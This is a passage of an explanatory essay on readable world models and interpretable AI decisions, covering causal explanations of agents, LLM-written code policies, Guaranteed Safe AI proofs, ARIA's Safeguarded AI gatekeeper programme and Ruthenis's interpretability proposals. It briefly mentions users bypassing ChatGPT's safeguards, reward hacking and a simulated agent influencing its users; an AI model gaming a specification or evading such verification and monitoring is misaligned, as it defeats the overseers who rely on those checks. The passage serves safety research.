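The groups without a causal graph scored little better than 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. The group given the simpler causal graph scored significantly higher than both. Its advantage over the group given no explanation was equivalent to about one more correct prediction out of eight. The group given the more detailed graph, which broke actions into smaller steps, did not score significantly higher than either group without a graph.

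Participants rated the causal explanations higher than the lists of relevant variables for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not significantly higher for helping them understand. Trust in the agent did not rise significantly either, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures that improved. Madumal and colleagues remark that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case higher trust would have been a bad result.

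Researchers are still developing this approach. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, also explains agents by reasoning over causal graphs. Singh and colleagues found a larger benefit from explanations in their coffee-making study, but for diagnosing failures rather than predicting actions.

The StarCraft explanations could be short because the agent had few options and each chain led to the reward in a few steps. A similar graph for chess would need to show which features of a position lead to a win. In the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster and AlphaZero disagreed about which features those were, so nobody could simply draw the graph in advance.

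### Policies written after reading the source code

A more direct way to make decisions readable is to write the policy as a short program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do this after reading the source code of a simulated environment, which they call a readable world model. Unlike in WorldCoder, the rules already exist, and the language model uses them to write the policy.

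The coding agent reads how actions change the state and what earns a reward, then writes a program that chooses actions, tests it and revises it. The finished program runs without the language model. It receives the same observations as the conventional agents in the comparison, so it can't look up hidden parts of the state while it plays.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 tasks in which the coding agent could try out its programs, including team battles in StarCraft, grid puzzles and simulated robots. On 15 of them, the programs did better on average than agents trained by standard reinforcement learning without a world model. They also needed much less practice on most tasks. In a puzzle about finding a key and opening a door, the program reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps in the environment, while DreamerV3, with its unlabelled world model, needed 400,000. The difference was small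 for a two-legged walker, at about 530,000 steps compared with 633,000 for a standard algorithm.

Other tests allowed no practice, only recorded data. On six tasks that involved following instructions in a grid world, the programs succeeded every time even without recorded examples, while the best conventional method succeeded in 65% of attempts after learning from the full set of recordings. The programs did worse than the best conventional method where precise movement mattered, averaging 59.9 against 80.6 on simulated running and hopping tasks and 17.4 against 34.8 on tasks with a robot hand.

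To measure the value of the source code, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a coding agent that had only task descriptions and a guide to the available observations and actions. On the 16 practice tasks, source access gave a higher average score on eight, a lower one on three and the same on five. The following table includes some of these tasks and two kitchen tasks in which a simulated robot had to complete four jobs using only recorded data:

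| Task and measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|
| Battle against a larger force, wins | 93.0% | 100% |
| Two-legged walker, score | 236 | 296 |
| Moon landing with wind, score | 281 | 278 |
| Kitchen with complete demonstrations, all four jobs done | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| Kitchen with partial demonstrations, all four jobs done | 3.0% | 92.3% |

The kitchen recordings included rewards for progress but no record of which object had reached its target position. The source code specified the conditions for each job, so the coding agent could work out which recorded movements belonged to the kettle and which to the burner. In a maze of four rooms, the source code showed that each internal wall had exactly one opening. A program that used this fact reached the goal in an average of 28.4 actions, compared with 34.4 for one that had to explore.

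Each result comes from only three runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The environments are also public and well known, so the language model may have memorized parts of their source code during training. If it did, the comparison would underestimate how much source access helps.

### What a reader can learn from the programs

Zhang and colleagues explain several rules from the finished programs. In one StarCraft battle, the program controls Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range. A Stalker retreats when the nearest visible enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units. For the first few steps after an attack, that distance increases to 5.7 units. As a result, Stalkers shoot and then back away while their weapons recharge, a tactic human players also use.

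The Zealots use a scoring rule, which can be written as follows:

```
score of an enemy Stalker = 0.2 · health + 0.1 · shield + 2 · distance / 9
attack the visible enemy Stalker with the lowest score
```

Health and shield are fractions of their maximum, and distance is in map units. As Zhang and colleagues say, the rule ranks enemies by distance, health and shields. The weights also show how much each one counts. An undamaged enemy 3 units away scores 0.97, and an enemy 5 units away with 10% health and no shield scores 1.13, so the Zealot attacks the undamaged one, which has the lower score. A difference of 1.35 units in distance outweighs any difference in damage, so the Zealots will mostly attack the nearest Stalker. A reader can work this out in a minute and predict the choice without running the game, which nobody could do for AlphaZero's move.

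The choice is still easier to predict than to justify. The listing gives no reason for a Stalker to retreat at 2.8 units instead of 3.5. It also shifts the direction of retreat by a fixed amount during the first 25 steps of the battle, perhaps because this worked in test battles, but no comment gives the reason. Zhang and colleagues did trace one such number to its source, for the two-legged walker. The robot kept falling because its body moved ahead of its supporting foot, so the coding agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, which let the robot switch legs earlier. An auditor who wants reasons as well as rules therefore needs the revision history and the failures that led to the revisions.

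A reader can tell from the code why some rules work. In a maze where the agent must stay near a goal, the program computes a desired velocity towards the goal and reduces it as the agent gets closer. It then accelerates or brakes based on the difference between the desired and actual velocities. If the agent overshoots, the desired velocity points backwards, so the agent brakes. The program has no arbitrary threshold for braking.

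Some policies written as code rely on recorded data instead of rules like this. For a simulated running robot, the coding agent used kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that chose each movement by comparing the current state with recorded ones. It learned from 10,000 recorded steps and performed about as well as the recordings. The few lines of code that make the comparison are easy to read, but the reason for a movement is spread over thousands of examples, much as it would be spread over the weights of a neural network.

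Zhang and colleagues support their claim that the programs are interpretable with selected listings that they explain themselves, so it is unclear how well other readers would understand the programs. However, one of their experiments tests whether reading a program is enough to predict its behaviour, although the reader was an AI system. They changed an environment and gave the coding agent the old program, the source code and a description of the new task. It could revise the program once, without running it.

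The coding agent's revisions worked almost perfectly in the grid puzzles, where programs that had mostly failed after a change in what they could see reached success rates of 98.7% to 100%. The revisions were unreliable in the battles. A program written for eight units against nine won 94.3% of battles after the agent revised it for ten against eleven, 13.7% for five against six and none for 27 against 30. When the units could see further than before, the old program won 97.7% of battles and the revised one only 71.3%. The agent had read the rules of both the game and the policy, and it still made the policy worse. When many units act at once, the results can be hard to predict from the rule each one follows.

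The battle program also contains a branch that applies only if the observation has exactly 136 entries, its length on that map. A program covering many maps might need many such branches, much as the more accurate world model of *Montezuma's Revenge* was also by far the longer one. A reader could still inspect a long policy line by line, but might no longer be able to tell which lines determine a given action.

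### When a readable model gives readable decisions

A decision can be readable without being the best possible, as in the king-and-queen ending. According to the tables, White can force checkmate within ten moves from any winning position. Chess books teach a simpler method, in which the queen gradually confines the enemy king and White's king then comes to help. It may take longer, but a beginner can follow it and say what each move is for. The move to c6 is also easy to explain, but because the plan is short enough for a reader to check every reply.

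Suppose the warehouse robot has three parcels to deliver and its planner looks for the shortest total route. There are six orders, so the log could list all six distances and show that going to shelf 1 first saves 12 metres over the next best order. This is a complete reason, and a reader can check it with a map. With ten parcels, there are 3,628,800 orders. The log could still report the two shortest routes, but the reader would have to trust that none of the others was shorter.

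The size of the advantage matters too. If the two best routes differ by only 10 centimetres, a tiny error in the map could reverse the robot's choice. The robot has little reason to choose one route over the other, so a person who looks for a purpose in the choice will probably invent one.

The explanation also depends on people understanding distance. If a neural network scored the routes instead, the log might show 0.83 for one and 0.79 for another. The reader would not learn why the first was better, even with only six orders to compare. A designer who needs explanations could keep distance as the measure and have the robot always deliver the nearest parcel first. The routes would sometimes be longer, but anyone in the warehouse could tell where the robot would go next.

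## Two proposals to rest safety on a readable world model

In two proposals, a readable world model is meant to keep an agent safe even if nobody can follow how the agent makes decisions. Guaranteed Safe AI would have a computer program check a proof that the agent's behaviour stays within set limits in the world model. The other proposal would find the concepts people care about inside a world model and use them to define the agent's goal.

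### Proofs about a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, written in the world model's terms, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, such as an upper limit on the probability that it causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a guarantee because tests can miss serious faults. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release.

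The strongest kind of guarantee is a formal proof. The verifier records it as a proof certificate, which a separate program of a few hundred lines can check step by step, even though finding the proof may take an enormous search. Users therefore don't need to understand the AI system or even the proof, as long as they trust the checking program. Similarly, a program can confirm every entry in a chess endgame table even when nobody can explain the moves.

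A valid certificate shows that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes. People have to judge whether the world does behave that way, so Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should ideally be understandable to humans. The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Language models could write much of the code for such world models, as GPT-4 did for WorldCoder, although making the world models accurate enough would be a challenge.

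### A valid proof and an unsafe power grid

Suppose an AI controller manages the electricity supply to a town with two power lines, either of which can carry the full load. The following invented certificate limits the risk of a blackout:

```
World model:    in any hour, each line fails with probability at most 0.001
                the two lines fail independently
                a failed line works again by the start of the next hour
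Specification:  probability of a blackout in one day ≤ 0.0001

Proof:  1. In every state the model allows, the controller keeps both lines
           connected and lets either one carry the full load.
        2. A blackout therefore requires both lines to fail in the same hour.
        3. Risk per hour:  at most 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
        4. Risk per day:   at most 24 × 0.000001 = 0.000024
```

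Step 1 is the hardest to prove if the controller is a neural network, because it has to hold for every state in the model. The rest is simple arithmetic. The proven risk is about a quarter of the limit, so the controller passes.

Suppose both lines cross the same valley, where an ice storm brings them down together on one day in a thousand. The actual risk of a blackout is then about 0.001 per day, ten times the limit and more than 40 times the proven figure. The checker still accepts the proof because every step follows from the model, which is built on the false assumption that the lines fail independently.

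Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. By that standard, the controller was never guaranteed safe. But a proof checker can't verify that a list of hazards is complete, so people have to notice the missing storm. Uber's model of pedestrians had a similar gap, which its engineers didn't fix until after the crash in Tempe.

A readable model makes such gaps easier to find. An engineer who sees the word "independently" can ask what might bring down both lines at once. Reading the weights of a neural simulator would be unlikely to prompt that question. The engineer could also make the model more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. If the model allows any connection between the two lines' failures, the worst case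 is that they always fail together. The risk is then up to 0.001 per hour, or 0.024 per day, which is 240 times the limit. The proof fails, and the town has to add a generator or a third line on another route.

This cautious model covers the ice storm without explicitly representing it, as long as the 0.001 figure includes failures caused by storms. But if engineers allow for every conceivable connection, there may be almost nothing they can certify.

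The wording of the specification also affects what the certificate guarantees. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The ice storm would cut off the town with or without the AI controller, so the outage would not count against the controller under this specification. That seems a fair way to judge the controller, but the certificate would give little information about how often the town loses power.

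### Objections about accuracy, harm and scale

The world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which then weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the agent provably meets the specification for n steps in the model. The probability that it also does so in the real world is then at least:

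```
(1 − ε)^n
```

For the power grid, an ε of 0.001 per hour gives 97.6% for a full day, so errors in the model could add a risk of up to 2.4%, about a thousand times the risk in the proof. Staying within the daily limit would require the model to be wrong in no more than about 3 hours in a million. A million hours is 114 years, so engineers would struggle to confirm this rate from experience.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can check them while the system is running.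 For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that detect when an assumption no longer holds and switch to a backup system. A similar monitor on the power lines could measure ice and start a generator before the lines fail.

Harm is difficult to specify, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can use a measurable substitute, but that risks reward hacking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow specifications, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Designers could also choose cautious rules that forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. It must also be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the agent has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score.

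For broader concepts, they allow a logical formula to contain predicates that a neural network evaluates. If a network evaluates `Harmed(person)`, a proof that it stays false has the same weakness as a robot's success classifier.

The objection about scale is that formal verification takes a lot of expert work even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work. They suggest training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the outside world, which would limit the danger of using it. Verifiers could also divide a large system into components and prove properties of each one. Where a full proof isn't feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees, such as a proven limit on the probability of failure.

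### What changed in ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts build a world model, search for proofs and train an agent whose behaviour was easy to verify. Teams of people would audit the world model, because every proof would depend on it.

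Dalrymple wanted a common language in which experts could define the objects and relations their own fields needed and then connect their models, rather than a single ontology for all applications. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model could change electricity demand in a grid model. He also hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He estimated that the agreement would require the approach to make advanced AI safe to use within 15 years and to provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

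In November 2025, ARIA dropped the planned machine-learning phase, in which a dedicated team would have developed AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later also cancelled a funding call for applications in physical systems, saying that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

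In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m intended for machine learning to tools for building models and checking proofs. She says the programme changed direction because AI has progressed faster than expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

In 2025 ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, and it did not report that world models had failed. But the cancelled call would have funded tests of the approach in physical settings, where an accurate world model is hardest to build. Existing projects were to continue to their planned end, so they may still produce some evidence. One team, for example, has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

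Software is an easier place to start, because its code determines much of what it will do. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs about software can still leave out a hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

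Ammann writes that, as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would spend less time checking whether a system meets its specification and more time checking the specification and the world model. People did badly at a similar task in the study by Siu and colleagues. The programme also funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the power grid, such a tool might describe a day when both lines fail together, and an engineer would judge whether this could happen. Researchers could test these tools by deliberately leaving out hazards and counting how many reviewers notice.

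### Reading the world model and nothing else

ARIA's programme asks people and AI to build a world model together. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis wants to read the world model that an advanced AI has already learned. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), he imagines tools that let researchers understand and edit this model but not read the AI's plans or goals. He argues that this would be enough to make the AI do what people intend.

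His argument starts from Wentworth's pointers problem. A designer who can't find the variable for something people value, such as happiness, in the AI's model has to settle for a measurement, such as whether a camera shows someone smiling. With a readable model, the designer could define the goal over the variable itself. Ruthenis describes three ways to use it:

1. Retrain the existing AI to pursue the chosen concept.
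2. Keep the world model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new policy to pursue the concept.
3. Keep the world model and write a search procedure by hand that finds plans for achieving the concept.

He suggests several concepts that could serve as the goal. Human values are the obvious candidate, but people may be too inconsistent for their values to form a single clear concept. Designers could instead look for the process by which people work out their values, the intended meaning of an instruction, or corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction.

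A commenter objected that two agents with the same ontology but different purposes would behave very differently. A chess player trying to lose, for instance, knows the same rules as one trying to win. Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed otherwise. Knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips, but designers who can find the concept can build a different agent that cares about it.

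This reply works for the two methods that discard the old agent. Retraining is riskier because the AI's original goals would still be unreadable, so nobody could check directly whether the new goal had replaced them. All three methods also depend on choosing the right concept and locating it precisely, because a powerful search may exploit any error, as Taylor feared.

Ruthenis gives two reasons to expect a readable world model. One is the hypothesis, related to work on natural latents, that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. The other is that many parts of an advanced AI would have to use its world model, so the model would probably store its concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out this format could decode the whole model at once instead of interpreting one concept at a time.

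Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against this from language models. Researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but it didn't mention the tower when the conversation was about Rome. The model apparently didn't store its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have overlooked some of the structure in current models and that more capable models will have more of it. The second claim is hard to test until such models exist.

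An AI could also learn sensible concepts that don't suit the designer's purpose. Ruthenis notes that an ontology that groups people by profession yields the concept of a mathematician, but one that groups them by ethnicity does not. A commenter concluded that an AI might have several versions of a concept people care about, or none, depending on its training. Designers would therefore have to influence what the AI learns as well as read what it has learned. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the kinds of concepts it had a use for, but he expected goals such as corrigibility to be more concrete than human values and easier to find.

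### A world model without an agent

Two years later, Ruthenis (2025) proposed in *Research Agenda* to build a readable world model separately from any agent. People would use it to learn things such as how to interpret neural networks, enhance human intelligence or solve the alignment problem.

Ruthenis's method relies on compression. Suppose a warehouse records the temperature of each of 1,000 parcels on ten shelves, and all the parcels on a shelf have the same temperature. A compression program can store ten temperatures instead of 1,000 by finding a new concept, the temperature of a shelf. Ruthenis expects a powerful enough program, given large and varied data, to find concepts at many levels in this way. It might describe a person in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, storing each shared fact only once.

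To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people understand, such as Python. The program could introduce new concepts, but each definition would add to its length. A neural network would make a long definition, because the program would have to list every parameter. He argues that the shortest program would instead build new concepts from a chain of simple definitions, which a reader could trace back to ordinary Python. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

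Much depends on whether the shortest description of the world consists of simple steps. Ruthenis's main evidence is that people understand complicated things, such as economies and living bodies, by breaking them into parts. But people may have succeeded mostly with things that are easy to break into parts. Short programs can also be hard to read, and Ruthenis expects the shortest description to contain some of the tricks that programmers use to make code as short as possible.

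Compression may also leave out concepts that are important but rare. If one parcel in a million is wedged between two shelves, recording its position as an exception may take less space than defining "wedged". The description would then be complete but have no term that a designer could use to forbid wedging.

Ruthenis thinks the theory for learning a concept from samples of its parts is well developed, but he has only an informal account of how to recognise a familiar concept in new data, as when a newspaper's front page refers to different events each day. Learning a concept takes many examples, and recognising examples requires already having some concepts. He has only preliminary ideas about how to start this process, but thinks the whole project could take three to five years.

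Commenters on the agenda were more doubtful. One thought the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the study of how to infer programs from data, and couldn't see what Ruthenis had that the field lacked. He replied that he would use other areas of theory, and offered to explain his reasons in private. Another commenter argued that a useful world model needs an agent to decide what is worth learning, since one could learn endless facts about the wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis answered that people could make this choice through the data they provide and the questions they ask.

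Another worry was that an accurate world model would have to simulate people and AI systems, and that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever uses the model. Ruthenis suggested leaving agents out of the data and modelling only physics or biology, for instance. That might make the model safer, but it would also remove most of what designers hoped to find in it under his 2023 proposal, such as a variable for people's happiness.

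### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent designed without a separate world model can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. In the paper's setting, a person gives the agent a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing any one of several such sequences. The agent is general if its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal of up to n steps.

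Anyone who can give this agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P, the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies:

```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to place a parcel succeed 70% of the time. An investigator offers it two goals for its next ten attempts, "at most k succeed" and "more than k succeed", and its first move shows which one it is pursuing. A good agent will pursue "more than k" if k is 6 or lower and "at most k" if k is 7 or higher. This switch shows that about seven attempts in ten succeed, even if nobody can find that number inside the agent.

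The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate of a probability of 0.9 can be off by at most about 0.045. For a probability of 0.001, the maximum error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The recovered model could therefore omit the event, since an agent can achieve nearly all its goals without knowing about it. A model recovered from the power-grid controller might not include an ice storm either.

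Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't recover anything from an agent that only has to get its next step right. They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

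Investigators can use this to inspect agents without a built-in structure, because it doesn't require access to the agents' internals. Richens and colleagues suggest using the recovered models to check the safety of plans, which could give Guaranteed Safe AI a world model where people can't write one. The theorem also supports the argument that if an AI can carry out complicated plans, accurate world models are possible.

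However, a recovered model may not be readable. For the test environment, it is a table of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The investigator also needs a list of states before starting, because the goals refer to them. If the states are camera images, the table gives the probability that one image follows another, but it has no variable for a parcel or a shelf. If the states are sets of named facts, people can read the entries, but the model contains only the distinctions that the investigator knew to include. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million states, so even a clearly labelled table would be too long to read.

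The theorem assumes the agent can see the complete state of its environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, which include most of what people value. Their method recovers how the environment behaves, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's own model, they must assume its actions are nearly optimal according to that model.

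The recovered model also doesn't show an agent's objective, because the investigator supplies every goal. An agent with a fixed objective may not accept those goals. Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening robot, for example, learned a single task, so an investigator could not use this method to find out what it had learned about the cabinet.
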